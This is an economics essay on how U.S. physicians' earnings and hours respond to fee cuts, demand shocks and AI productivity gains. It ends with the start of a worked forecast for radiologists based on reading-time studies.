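*The Earnings and Labor Supply of U.S. Physicians* (Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways U.S. doctors are paid. Large employers such as teaching hospitals often pay only a salary, while other employers pay for each unit of work. A doctor who is the sole owner of a practice keeps its profit, and partners in a larger practice usually receive a wage plus a share of the profit.

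Suppose each doctor in a group provides 5,000 services a year at a fee of $120. Rent, equipment and support staff cost $300,000 per doctor whatever the volume, which leaves $300,000 for the doctor. Volume then falls by 20 percent, to 4,000 services.

| Pay rule | Income before | Income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | $300,000 | $300,000 | none |
| $60 per service | $300,000 | $240,000 | −20% |
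| All the profit from their own work | $300,000 | $180,000 | −40% |

The salaried doctor's employer loses $120,000 in fees but still pays the full salary, so the salary is safe only until the contract ends or the employer's reserves run out.

Many practices mix these rules. If five partners employ five salaried doctors and volume falls 20 percent, the partners' combined profit drops from $1.5 million to $0.3 million, or $60,000 each. Eight doctors can now do all the work, so the partners can raise their income to $180,000 each by dismissing two of the salaried doctors. Salaried jobs then fall by 40 percent, twice the fall in volume, which may help explain why some radiology practices dismissed associates in 2020.

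Evidence from a rise in fees also suggests that owners are the most exposed. In 2013 Medicaid began paying primary care doctors more. Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues report in *Government payments and labor market fundamentals combine to drive physicians’ high earnings* that about half of the extra money went to the doctors' earnings, which rose by about 5 percent. In small practices made up mostly of primary care doctors, earnings rose by 10 percent. Fee cuts may reach doctors' earnings more slowly, because employers are often reluctant to lower salaries.

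Forecasters should find out how many members of a profession own their practices, and they need data that include owners' profits. Business income makes up a quarter of physicians' earnings, and Gottlieb and colleagues found that surveys systematically understate it.

### Does a cap on training places protect the number of jobs?

About 50,000 people apply to American MD programs each year, and around 45 percent get in. Graduates then compete for residencies, the hospital posts where doctors train in a specialty. According to the LessWrong essay on radiology automation, these limits on entry mean that a fall in demand need not reduce the number of radiologists and should lower their wages instead. This effectively assumes a labour supply elasticity, η, close to zero.

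But a cap only sets a maximum, so the argument depends on there being more applicants than places. If a specialty has 1,000 places and 1,500 applicants, and falling pay deters a fifth of the applicants, 1,200 remain and every place still fills. If it deters two fifths, 900 remain and 100 places stay empty.

Before that point, falling pay changes who enters the specialty. Gottlieb and colleagues used new doctors' scores on a licensing exam to measure how Medicare's fees affect their choice of specialty. They estimated that if Medicare raised its hourly payments for internal medicine to the level of dermatology, the average score of new internists would rise by 0.46 standard deviations. Only relative pay matters in their model, so a cut in one specialty's pay would send its strongest applicants elsewhere. Because the model holds the number of training places fixed, it can't show whether hospitals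 would close some. The exam has been pass or fail since 2022, so forecasters now have to watch the number of applicants per place instead of scores.

Physicians' pay may have to fall a long way before training places go unfilled. After adjusting for hours and training costs, Gottlieb and colleagues estimate that physicians earn 25 percent more over their careers than lawyers do. A pay cut of about 20 percent would remove that advantage (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Radiologists' pay could probably fall further than most physicians' pay, since it is higher than their hours and length of training would predict. But heart surgery was also highly paid, and a third of its training places were empty in 2007.

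A cap on entry does not stop doctors from leaving. Among doctors aged 56 to 70, fee changes that raised earnings by 10 percent lowered the chance of retiring that year by about 0.5 percentage points. Doctors of that age make up a third of the profession, so if pay cuts have an equal and opposite effect, a 20 percent cut would lead an extra 0.3 percent of all doctors to retire each year. The response to a given change in income was about three times as large when the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, created a lasting increase in insured patients. At that rate, the same cut would lead around an extra 1 percent of all doctors to retire each year.

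The essay's argument is therefore a good guide to the first few years after a shock but a weaker one to the next fifteen. Its prediction about wages also needs care because Medicare sets its fees centrally, so the fee per scan does not fall just because doctors order fewer scans. A radiologist paid per scan would work fewer hours and earn less a year, but the same per hour. A forecaster who looked only at hourly pay would miss the drop in annual income.

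Licensing also protects demand by limiting who can compete. None of the ten AI radiology products checked for the essay was legal for patients to use on their own. While that remains true, the software can raise radiologists' output, but patients cannot buy it to replace a radiologist.

### Can doctors create their own demand?

Patients rely on doctors to tell them what treatment they need, and insurers usually pay most of the bill. Doctors who are short of work may therefore be able to make up for it by recommending extra services. Supplier-induced demand means the extra services that professionals recommend because their own income has fallen. If it is large, hours worked will have fallen less in past slumps than the drop in patients would suggest.

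Gruber and Owings (1996), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, studied how obstetricians responded to having fewer babies to deliver as the American birth rate fell between 1970 and 1982. A caesarean paid more than a normal delivery, and Gruber and Owings found that a 10 percent fall in the birth rate raised the probability of a caesarean by 0.6 percentage points.

The extra caesareans made up for very little of the lost income. Suppose an obstetrician who delivers 100 babies a year charges $2,000 for a normal delivery and $3,000 for a caesarean. Losing ten deliveries costs at least $20,000. If an extra 0.6 percent of the remaining 90 deliveries are caesareans, that is about half an operation and around $540 in extra fees, less than 3 percent of the loss. Obstetricians may have recovered more in other ways, such as extra tests, which the caesarean rate doesn't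 measure. Some mothers may also have asked for the operation.

Other evidence from childbirth supports the idea that doctors' advice affects demand. Mothers who are doctors are about 10 percent less likely to have a caesarean than comparable women, and financial incentives hardly change the care they receive. But the response to a fall in demand depends on pay rules. Between 1989 and 1996 the birth rate fell by 10 percent, and the caesarean rate fell by 13 percent instead of rising. One explanation is the spread of managed care, a form of insurance that removed much of doctors' financial reason to choose the operation.

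Heart surgeons recovered about 70 percent of the income they lost to Medicare's 1987 fee cut. Winnie Yip of Harvard studied 232 of them in New York and Washington State. By 1989, the surgeons who had lost the most were performing more bypasses, and more complex ones, on both Medicare and privately insured patients. Medicare's planners had assumed that doctors would recover 50 percent of lost income, according to AHRQ.

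Healthcare Economist's *Effect of Decreasing Medicare Reimbursement Rates on CABG Surgeries* (2010) points out that part of that recovery may have come from surgeons recording operations as more complex than before without changing what they did. Income gained this way does not mean they worked more hours. Recovering income might also have been much harder if cardiologists had been taking the surgeons' patients.

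### Why lower fees can also mean less care

Studies of other fee changes find that doctors provide less when fees fall. In 1997 Medicare merged its 210 regional payment areas into 89, which raised fees in many rural counties and lowered them in many cities for reasons unrelated to local demand. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, compared counties with different fee changes and found that a 2 percent rise in fees led to about 3 percent more care per Medicare patient. The response built up over several years and was strongest for treatments that patients can postpone or do without, such as cataract surgery. Cancer treatment and dialysis hardly changed.

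The two sets of findings differ partly because a fee cut gives doctors less reason to provide each service (the price effect) but also a reason to work more to recover their income (the income effect). The income effect is larger when the payer provides more of a doctor's income. If a payer provides 80 percent of a surgeon's income, a 10 percent cut in its fees lowers that income by 8 percent. If it provides only 10 percent, the same cut lowers the surgeon's income by 1 percent, although the fee for each service has fallen just as much.

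NBER's *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births* uses this reasoning to explain why doctors tended to make up for Medicare cuts by doing more work but gave Medicaid patients less care. The surgeons Yip studied had lost a lot of income. In the 1997 reform, by contrast, fees changed by less than 2 percent in a typical affected county, so even a doctor who treated only Medicare patients would hardly have felt poorer.

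The size of the price effect is also uncertain. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (*Physician fees and procedure intensity*) attributed half to three quarters of the gap in caesarean rates between Medicaid and privately insured mothers to fees. A replication with the same data, *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, found that other trends explained much of the effect they had attributed to fees, and estimated that paying $1,000 more for a caesarean raises the rate by only about one percentage point. Clemens and Gottlieb could not tell whether the extra care for Medicare patients came at the expense of privately insured patients, so their estimate may overstate the change in doctors' total work.

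Lower fees can also affect the work doctors do later. *How Would Medicare for All Affect Health System Capacity?* (Clemens, Gottlieb and Hicks, 2020) found that doctors in specialties whose Medicare fees fell spent less time on activities such as further training and professional contacts. They also became less willing to accept new patients, especially those on Medicaid. A forecast based on the first year after a fee cut would miss these effects.

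### How much of a fee reaches the doctor

Gottlieb and colleagues measured doctors' incomes more completely than earlier researchers had by linking the tax returns of 965,000 physicians from 2005 to 2017 to the national register of doctors and Medicare's billing records. Medicare regularly revises the relative value units (RVUs) for individual services, so doctors who perform different mixes of services gain or lose different amounts. Gottlieb and colleagues compared doctors of the same specialty in the same year, using each doctor's average mix of services so that the measure did not reflect changes in behaviour.

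Among doctors aged 40 to 55, a 10 percent rise in Medicare fees raised their income by 2.4 percent. They also billed for 4.4 percent more work, after allowing for the higher value of each service. Most of the response came from treating more patients, and little from repeating procedures on the same ones.

For each extra $100 that Medicare paid, doctors' personal earnings rose by $62. But private insurers often base their fees on Medicare's, so a rise in Medicare's fees brings in more money from them too. Doctors received about $25 of each extra $100 from Medicare and private insurers combined. The rest presumably went to other staff, practice costs and employers. Forecasters who multiply a fee cut by a profession's total billings will greatly overstate the loss to its members.

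The supply elasticity is about 0.4, much smaller than the 1.5 Clemens and Gottlieb found. The lower figure measures how individual doctors respond to fee changes that may not last, while the higher one measures how whole areas respond over several years, when practices have time to buy equipment and change how they work. A forecast for the year after a fee change should use an elasticity close to 0.4, and one for a decade later should allow for a larger response.

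### Who keeps the time that AI saves

Suppose AI raises the hourly output of the doctors in the first example by 25 percent, so that the same 5,000 services take 20 percent fewer hours. If nobody orders more services, hours fall as much as they would after a 20 percent drop in demand. Incomes are very different, though, because the doctors still collect fees for all 5,000 services.

| Pay rule | Volume falls 20% | AI saves 20% of hours, same fee | Payer then cuts the doctor's part of the fee by 20% |
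|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Per service | $240,000 | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| All the profit | $180,000 | $300,000 | $240,000 |

In the middle column, doctors who are paid per service or keep the profit earn the same for 20 percent fewer hours. Salaried doctors gain only if their employer shortens their hours. In the mixed partnership, dismissing two salaried doctors would raise each partner's income to $420,000. The table excludes the price of the software, and a supplier with few competitors could charge enough to take much of the gain.

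The final column assumes that the payer cuts only the $60 portion of the fee that pays for doctors' work. The doctors' hourly pay then returns to its old level, but they have fewer hours to bill for. They end up in much the same position as after a fall in demand, except that the owner still receives the full $300,000 for practice costs.

Doctors who can influence demand have a reason to provide more services both before and after the fee cut. Before the cut, each hour of work pays 25 percent more. If doctors respond as they do to higher fees, an elasticity of 0.4 implies 9 percent more services, and hours fall by about 13 percent instead of 20. With an elasticity of 1.5, services would rise by 40 percent and hours would increase. But that estimate comes from very small fee changes, so it is a weak basis for predicting the response to a 25 percent rise. After the cut, doctors have spare hours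 and less income, as the obstetricians did. Radiologists have less influence over demand than most doctors because they mainly read scans that others have ordered, although they can recommend follow-up scans.

High fees can also attract competitors. Clemens and Gottlieb found modest evidence that non-radiologists provided more MRI scans where Medicare paid more. If AI makes scans much quicker to read while the fee stays high, other specialists will have more reason to buy scanners and read the scans themselves.

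How long doctors keep the saving depends on how fast payers revise their fees. Medicare has begun revising its fees routinely. In 2026 it cut the work values and assumed times of nearly all services that doctors don't bill by time by 2.5 percent, and it will calculate a new reduction every three years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025). TechTarget reports that Medicare reviews only a small share of its billing codes each year, which Medicare says leaves some work values too high. Radiology is among the specialties that lose income, according to the Michigan State Medical Society's *CMS Finalizes 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Rule*.

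These reductions would recover a large AI saving very slowly. If each round stayed at 2.5 percent, Medicare would need nine rounds, the last in 2050, to lower work values by 20 percent. The reduction is based on a general productivity figure, not on the time saved on any particular scan, and brand-new codes valued for 2026 are exempt. Medicare can also review a single service when the way doctors perform it changes, and could then cut its value much further at once. Gottlieb and colleagues describe the timing of such reviews as uncertain, so a forecast should give a range of dates for the fee cut.

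Fees also change for reasons unrelated to saved time. Medicare's rates for most doctors will fall by an average of 2.31 percent in 2027, mainly because a one-year increase of 2.5 percent expires, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026). The drop is therefore not a sign that Medicare is reclaiming AI's savings.

Medicare may also start paying for the software itself. Its proposed rules for hospital outpatient departments, issued in July 2026, include a separate framework for services that rely on algorithms, called "Software as a Medical Service" (Ropes & Gray, *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules*, 2026). Under such a framework, a hospital could receive money for using AI even if its radiologists' fees fell, and the radiologists would share that money only if their contracts said so.

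## Which responses carry over to AI and which do not

Differences between AI and a past shock determine whether a response to that shock would also appear when AI takes over the work. For example, a practice that loses patients loses income within weeks, but when AI saves doctors time, they may keep that time for years while insurers revise their fees. The table compares AI with three past shocks on the six differences that matter most.

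| Question | Cancelled procedures, 2020 | Stents | Chinese imports | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work come back? | Yes, mostly within months | No | No | Only if lower prices bring extra orders |
| Does the price fall for customers? | No | Surgeons' fees fell, but for other reasons | Yes, but Chinese factories got the extra orders | Only if fees follow costs down |
| Who keeps the saving? | There was none | Surgeons had none to share | Shoppers and importing firms | Employers, owners, customers or the software supplier |
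| Are the jobs people would move to also exposed? | Yes, for a few weeks | No | Other factory jobs often were | Many are |
| Does the shock keep growing? | No | For about a decade | Until about 2010 | Yes, if models keep improving |
| How fast does it arrive? | In weeks | Over about ten years | Over about twenty years | Unknown |

No past shock matches AI on every row, so a forecaster has to judge each response separately by asking why people responded that way and whether the same reason would apply to AI. The judgments below cover only professions where φε is below 1, because otherwise AI does not reduce the need for labour.

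| Response | Shock that showed it | Condition it needed | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours | Cancelled procedures, stents | Employers expected patients back, or members controlled their own workload | Carries over for owners and the self-employed, but not for most employees |
| Shared pay cuts | Cancelled procedures | Income fell at once and practices wanted to keep their team | Does not carry over until fees fall |
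| Layoffs of support staff first | Cancelled procedures, fluoridation | The whole office had less to do | Carries over for clerical staff, but not for hands-on staff |
| Fewer entrants | Dial telephones, stents, Chinese imports | Employers could shrink by not replacing leavers, or students saw poor prospects | Carries over |
| Moves to other places | Fluoridation | The shock had missed other places | Does not carry over |
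| A changed mix of services | Stents, cash machines | Related services were out of the shock's reach | Carries over, but may not last |
| Induced demand | Falling birth rate | Patients relied on advice and insurers paid per service | Carries over, but makes up little of the loss |
| Lasting earnings losses | Chinese imports, mass layoffs | Workers' skills were worth less elsewhere | Carries over, and could be larger |

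### Shorter hours and shared pay cuts

In 2020, employers cut physicians' hours rather than laying them off, partly because they expected patients to return. Suppose a clinic would spend $20,000 to replace a technician and $4,000 a month to keep an idle one. It would save money by keeping the technician through a three-month closure, which costs $12,000, but not through a year-long one. This reason for keeping workers does not apply when AI removes the work permanently, because the employer will not need to replace them.

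Shorter hours can still last if people control their own workload. Heart surgeons kept operating for years while each did fewer bypasses. Partners in a practice could respond to AI similarly, and more comfortably, because they would still collect the fees. Employees usually need their employer's consent to work less. *Yes, AI Will Take Jobs* (Ascott, 2026) describes a study inside an American technology company where employees could use AI tools freely and their work did not get lighter. A single company is weak evidence, but we would expect this result when an employer sets the hours and has more work to assign.

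Practices shared pay cuts across their staff in 2020 because their income fell suddenly and they hoped to have the same team when patients returned. AI doesn't reduce revenue until payers lower their fees, so practices have no immediate reason to cut pay. Pay may fall later because fees drop or more people compete for each job, but owners could dismiss some staff instead of sharing the cuts.

### Support staff and newcomers

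When patients stop coming, everyone in the office has less to do, and employers tend to dismiss the people they can most easily replace. AI changes who is dismissed because it reduces the work of some staff and not others. Suppose an imaging centre employs two radiologists and eight technologists, who position the patients and run the scanners. If the number of scans halves, the centre needs one radiologist and four technologists. If AI halves the time it takes to read a scan, the centre needs one radiologist but still needs all eight technologists.

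Clerical staff are in a weaker position because software can do much of their work. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs, based on savings, age, transferable skills and the number of jobs nearby. In a later version of the paper, 34.7 million workers are in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI. Of these, 23.9 million are in occupations with an above-average ability to cope, and 3.3 million are in occupations with a low one. In the January version, the low-scoring group was mainly clerical and administrative workers. So receptionists and billing clerks are still likely to lose their jobs before doctors do, as in 2020, but for a different reason.

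The response most likely to carry over to AI is that fewer people enter the affected occupations. Factories, telephone companies and heart surgery programmes all took in fewer people, under very different conditions. An employer that stops hiring pays no severance and can keep its existing staff, whether the work disappears because of imports or software. Students also have more reason to avoid a profession if the shock keeps growing. Someone who starts medical training at 20 and finishes at 32 has to guess what software will be able to do twelve years later. But where a profession has more applicants than training places, the number of entrants will not fall until the surplus of applicants runs out.

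Hiring freezes can absorb only a slow decline in the need for labour, because only about 3 percent of a profession retires each year. If φε is 0.5, lower prices would restore half of the lost work, so output per hour could grow by about 6 percent a year before employers needed to dismiss anyone. If output per hour instead doubled in five years, the need for labour would fall by about 7 percent a year, and employers would have to lay people off even if they hired nobody.

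### Moving away, changing services and creating demand

Some dentists could escape fluoridation by moving to a nearby county. In *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It*, Pethokoukis (2025) reports that the economists James Heckman and Hanming Fang argue that Chinese imports mainly moved jobs between American regions. If they are right, the national loss was small because other regions were growing. A software update reaches every region in the same week, so moving to another region would protect workers much less. Professionals could still gain by moving to places with unmet demand, such as rural areas short of doctors, but they could have done that before AI.

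Shifting to other services carries over better. Heart surgeons took on more valve and lung operations, and bank tellers did more selling. A radiologist could likewise spend more time on procedures that require a needle or catheter. But AI may later take over the new service too. If a radiologist spends a year learning a procedure and practises it for twenty years, training takes up about 5 percent of the total time. If software takes over the procedure after four years of practice, training takes up 20 percent. People will be less willing to retrain if they expect the new work not to last.

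Doctors who lose work to AI will have the same reason to recommend extra services as obstetricians did when the birth rate fell. But the obstetricians' extra caesareans recovered less than 3 percent of their lost income, so induced demand is unlikely to restore many hours. AI might even weaken induced demand, since patients can ask a chatbot whether they need a follow-up scan and insurers can use software to check claims. Doctors may also order more scans because each one is quicker to read, but that is a separate effect, which φε or q should already include.

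### Lasting losses and what retraining can recover

Layoffs cause lasting losses partly because some skills are useful only in one job or industry. Research on whether professionals lose more than other workers is mixed. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Braga (2018) in which wages fell by 20 percent after a layoff for people with a bachelor's degree and by 3 percent for those who had not finished high school. They also cite Athey and colleagues (2024), who found smaller losses among more educated workers in Sweden. Neffke and colleagues (2024) found that laid-off workers who moved to a more skilled occupation caught up within seven years, while those who moved to a less skilled one never did.

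Professionals whose skills lose value with every employer at once may have to change occupation, so we should expect them to lose more than professionals did in past layoffs. Manning and Aguirre's index may understate this risk. It rates skills as more transferable when they suit occupations that BLS expects to grow, and BLS's projections make only conservative allowances for AI. A lawyer could therefore score well because of job openings that AI will also eliminate.

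*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on retraining. It uses records from the main US job training programme, funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), to match each of about 108,000 trainees with a similar person from a similarly exposed occupation who received only help finding a job. In the August 2025 version, trainees from the more exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. Those who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained only about $1,040, or 29 percent less.

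In a later version, Hyman and colleagues extended the data to 2024. The gain for people from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mostly because trainees moved into less exposed occupations. This is encouraging, but it also shows how much retraining depends on having such occupations to move into.

The gains may not last. The August 2025 version follows people for only three quarters after training, and the gains were largest when employers were short of staff. Many of the trainees from the most exposed occupations had been cashiers, office clerks or customer service representatives, so the results provide little evidence about dentists or lawyers. People who choose training, or whose caseworkers approve it, may also be more motivated than the people they were matched with.

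Randomised studies, which avoid that last problem, find much smaller gains. A review of 56 such studies from the United States, by David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff and published by Anthropic, found that offering someone a training place raised their earnings by about $1,000 a year on average and cost about $13,000. A gain of $3,000 per quarter would be about twelve times as large. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some people who are offered a place never train, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. Programmes that train people with employers in a growing industry did several times better than average, though attempts to copy them often failed. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

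Most displaced workers don't get any retraining. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined about 23 million periods of participation in WIOA programmes, which also include job search help. Only about 5 percent of participants were retrained. Among those with usable records, 27 percent returned to their old occupation and 45 percent to their old industry. Returning often made sense when those occupations were still hiring, but it would be a poor choice for people whose occupation AI was shrinking. Jacobs and Canedy measure automation exposure by how routine a job is, and they note that moving to less routine work can increase a person's exposure to AI.

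### Why the speed of AI adoption matters

All of these responses work better when people have time. Levy Yeyati isolates the effect of speed by comparing a slow and a fast path in a model where AI eventually takes over 35 percent of all labour tasks in the economy on both. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. At the peak, about 2.6 percent of the workforce loses its work each year on the slow path, compared with about 8.8 percent on the fast one.

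Displaced workers then wait to retrain and find new jobs, and the economy can handle only a limited number of them a year. If U people are waiting and the maximum is Z a year, the number who return to work each year is

Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

1.26 is the rate at which people would return if there were no queue, which means an average wait of about nine and a half months. For a maximum of 100 people a year, the formula gives these results.

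| People waiting | Returning to work per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 10 months |
| 100 | 72 | 17 months |
| 300 | 98 | 37 months |

With 300 people waiting, the system is nearly full, so additional arrivals mostly lengthen the wait. While they wait, people sometimes get the chance to leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early, and they take it if it is worth more to them than continuing to wait. Faster adoption makes waiting less attractive because it lengthens the queue and because it sends retrained workers into the remaining jobs in larger numbers at once, which pushes down pay there. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8.0 percent on the slow path to 26.0 percent on the fast one.

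Levy Yeyati took some of the inputs from data and assumed others.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share who leave for good on the slow path | 8.0% | A January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced American workers |
| How strongly people respond to worse prospects | A 10-week benefit extension lowers the monthly chance of leaving by 0.5 points | Studies of unemployment benefits |
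| Return to work without a queue | 1.26 per year | WIOA training records |
| Tasks eventually automated | 35% | Assumed |
| Maximum returning to work per year | 2.6% of the workforce | Assumed |
| Length of the transition | 14.6 or 4.4 years | Assumed |

The 8.0 percent is therefore an input that Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to match. Only the rise to 26.0 percent is a prediction, and it depends heavily on the assumed capacity. If the economy could handle only half as many people a year, 24.4 percent would leave even on the slow path and 45.3 percent on the fast one. Levy Yeyati calls the lack of any measurement of this capacity the model's main empirical limitation. A capacity of 2.6 percent of the American workforce is over 4 million people a year, while WIOA trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the model's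 capacity also includes people who find new work without a course, but nobody knows how far the total capacity could expand.

The survey figure has limits too. It covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the people who had left the labour force stayed out. The rate also varied with age, from 4 percent among those under 35 to 18 percent among those aged 55 to 67. The same rates would give an overall rate of about 10 percent in a profession with 20 percent of its members in the youngest group, 45 percent in the middle and 35 percent in the oldest.

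A forecaster should use Levy Yeyati's model for the direction and rough scale of the effect, and apply it to the whole economy. Radiologists displaced by AI would face a long queue only if AI displaced many other people in the same years, because there are too few radiologists to lengthen it much themselves. Governments can shorten the queue by preparing early. Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation, recommends that future help for displaced workers match the scale of the disruption and avoid complex approval processes that delay it. Expanding capacity gradually would still leave most of the cost in place. If capacity grew by 5 percent a year in the model, the productivity gain needed to justify the faster path would fall only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent.

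### A sudden inflow of competitors

AI's arrival could resemble a fall in demand, but it could also resemble a sudden influx of skilled competitors, like the one American mathematicians faced after the Soviet Union collapsed. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), estimate that 336 Soviet mathematicians settled in the United States, where about 29,000 mathematicians had been publishing. From 1992 to 2008, the newcomers published an average of 20 more papers each than the Americans.

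Soviet and American mathematicians had worked in isolation from each other and specialised in different fields. Soviet mathematicians had published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose research did not.

The mathematicians with the most overlap published fewer papers after 1992, including about a fifth fewer among the most cited tenth. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and the effect on leaving was largest for people early in their careers. The losses were at least as large in 2000–2008 as in the 1990s. In 1991, 12 percent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed, and the American Mathematical Society named the arrival of highly qualified immigrants as a leading cause.

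Funders did not pay for more mathematics when the émigrés arrived. Federal funding for mathematical research at universities fell slightly after inflation in the 1990s. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb the émigrés, and all refused. The émigrés' papers roughly replaced the ones the Americans no longer wrote.

*Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that American mathematicians also moved away from the fields that received many émigrés. According to *Labor Market Mobility in "Idea Space"* (Picker, 2013), mathematicians who switched topic took longer to produce their next paper, and new entrants avoided Soviet-style topics for two decades. Tenured mathematicians were less likely to switch.

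For a small shock, the formulas for pay and the number of established workers are the same whether AI is compared to an influx of newcomers or to a fall in demand. If newcomers add 10 percent to the hours on offer, pay falls by 10/(η + φε) percent and some established workers leave, and a 10 percent fall in demand has the same effects. But newcomers tend to raise total output, while a fall in demand lowers it, and newcomers can also bring knowledge that others use.

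An inflow of workers is the better analogy when customers can buy the AI's output directly, as when a publisher uses a translation program instead of an agency. It also suits work with a fixed number of paid places, such as university posts, research grants or journal pages. In those cases a forecaster should look at which specialties AI is best at and who lacks a secure position. A fall in demand is the better analogy when professionals use the software themselves and customers order no more than before, as when a radiology practice reads the same number of scans in half the time.

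The mathematicians who wrote papers with an émigré avoided the drop in highly cited papers, but this may not mean that working with AI protects people. Borjas and Doran point out that these co-authors were not a random group, and even they produced no more highly cited papers than before. The émigrés were also few, and the best of them could not be copied as an AI system can.

### Do past shocks understate or overstate AI's effects?

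People who think past shocks understate the effects of AI argue that displaced workers have always had other jobs to move into. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators became secretaries, and surgeons who lost bypass operations turned to repairing valves. AI that improves at clerical, legal and accounting work together could remove the old job and many of the alternatives. In his main calculation, Levy Yeyati assumes that automation does not reach the sector that takes in displaced workers. If it did, pay and hiring there could also fall, and more than 26 percent of displaced workers might leave on the fast path.

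The opposite argument starts from Autor's point that AI, unlike Chinese imports, lowers costs for the firms that use it. Those firms can then cut prices and attract more orders. Adoption of past technologies has also been gradual. If AI takes decades to spread, as the telephone exchange did, most professions can shrink through retirement. But the pace of past adoption is weak evidence about software that firms can install without replacing equipment, and extra orders protect jobs only if there are enough of them and people are still needed to fill them.

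Both sides can be right, because they mostly argue about different things. Extra orders and slow adoption reduce the number of people who lose their jobs, while AI exposure in the other jobs they could take increases how much each of them loses. If 5 percent of a profession are displaced and lose 2.8 years of pay each, the average loss across the profession is the same as if 10 percent are displaced and lose 1.4 years each, but half as many people bear it.

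Different kinds of evidence would settle each part of the dispute.

- Researchers could follow people who leave exposed occupations and compare their pay after several years with that of people who left the same occupations before AI. If AI is also reaching the jobs they move to, the more recent leavers should do worse at the same level of national unemployment. The gains that Hyman and colleagues found from moving to less exposed work should also shrink.
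- Records of prices and orders from firms that adopted AI, alongside similar firms that had not, would show how much of the saving customers receive and how much more they buy. A φε well below 1 would mean that extra orders offer little protection.
- Annual growth in output per hour can be compared with the rate at which people retire. In the earlier example, retirements could absorb growth of up to about 6 percent a year, so several years of faster growth would count against the argument that adoption is slow enough.
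- Counts of jobs in new occupations would show whether AI is creating alternatives. Brookings notes that studies of AI and labour demand naturally focus on occupations that already exist, so they could miss this growth. It would help displaced workers only if they had the skills to do the new jobs.

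## A worked forecast for radiologists

Computer scientists have predicted the decline of radiologists for a decade, so forecasters can compare those predictions with what happened. A new forecast needs five inputs: the share of their working day radiologists spend reading images, how much of that time AI saves, how many more scans doctors order as a result, how fast demand for imaging grows for other reasons, and how the number of radiologists responds to pay.

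### How much of the day radiologists spend reading

The usual figure for how much of their time radiologists spend reading images comes from the autumn of 2012, when a trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at three hospitals in and around Vancouver for about 154 hours. They spent 36.4 percent of their time interpreting images (Yee, 2013, *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*). They spent another 12.7 percent deciding how technologists should carry out each scan, and 7.1 percent was personal time. The remaining 43.8 percent included supervising scans, image-guided procedures, teaching and advising other doctors.

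Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, arrived at 66.7 percent in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025) by averaging the same observations with a study of a trainee in brain imaging. His category includes performing procedures as well as interpreting images. He also ran his model with 80 percent because both studies leaned towards teaching hospitals.

Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, uses the 36 percent figure to argue that radiologists who read faster would shift their time to other tasks. That is less plausible for remote readers, who have no patients to see and no scans to supervise. Remote reading has become an integral part of radiology departments, according to the American College of Radiology's *Chapter Champions*. Nobody seems to have timed remote readers as the observer timed the Vancouver staff, so 80 percent is a guess at the share of their time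 spent reading, and the true share may be higher.

### How much time AI saves

The largest recent saving comes from a Singapore hospital, where eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then, after a four-week break, reported the same films with software that sorted them by urgency and helped draft the reports. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) found that the median time per film fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, or 73 percent. The saving was 90 percent on normal films and 36 percent on the most urgent ones. These figures probably overstate the gain. The radiologists had already seen each film when they used the AI, and a different computer system recorded the times in each session.

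Other studies find much smaller time savings. *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* reports a 35 percent saving for an experienced neuroradiologist on 30 MRI cases. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one radiologist wrote reports 27 percent faster with AI drafts, another was 11 percent faster and a third was 9 percent slower. The average saving was 8 percent, which could be due to chance.

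Some tools may save no time. Langlotz said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software for detecting and prioritising abnormalities can slow radiologists down because they have to check every finding it flags.

Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, reviewed 21 studies and found that the time savings came mostly from normal scans, which limits the total savings. If 40 percent of scans are normal and each takes half as long to read as the others, software that handled all the normal scans without a radiologist would cut total reading time by only 25 percent.

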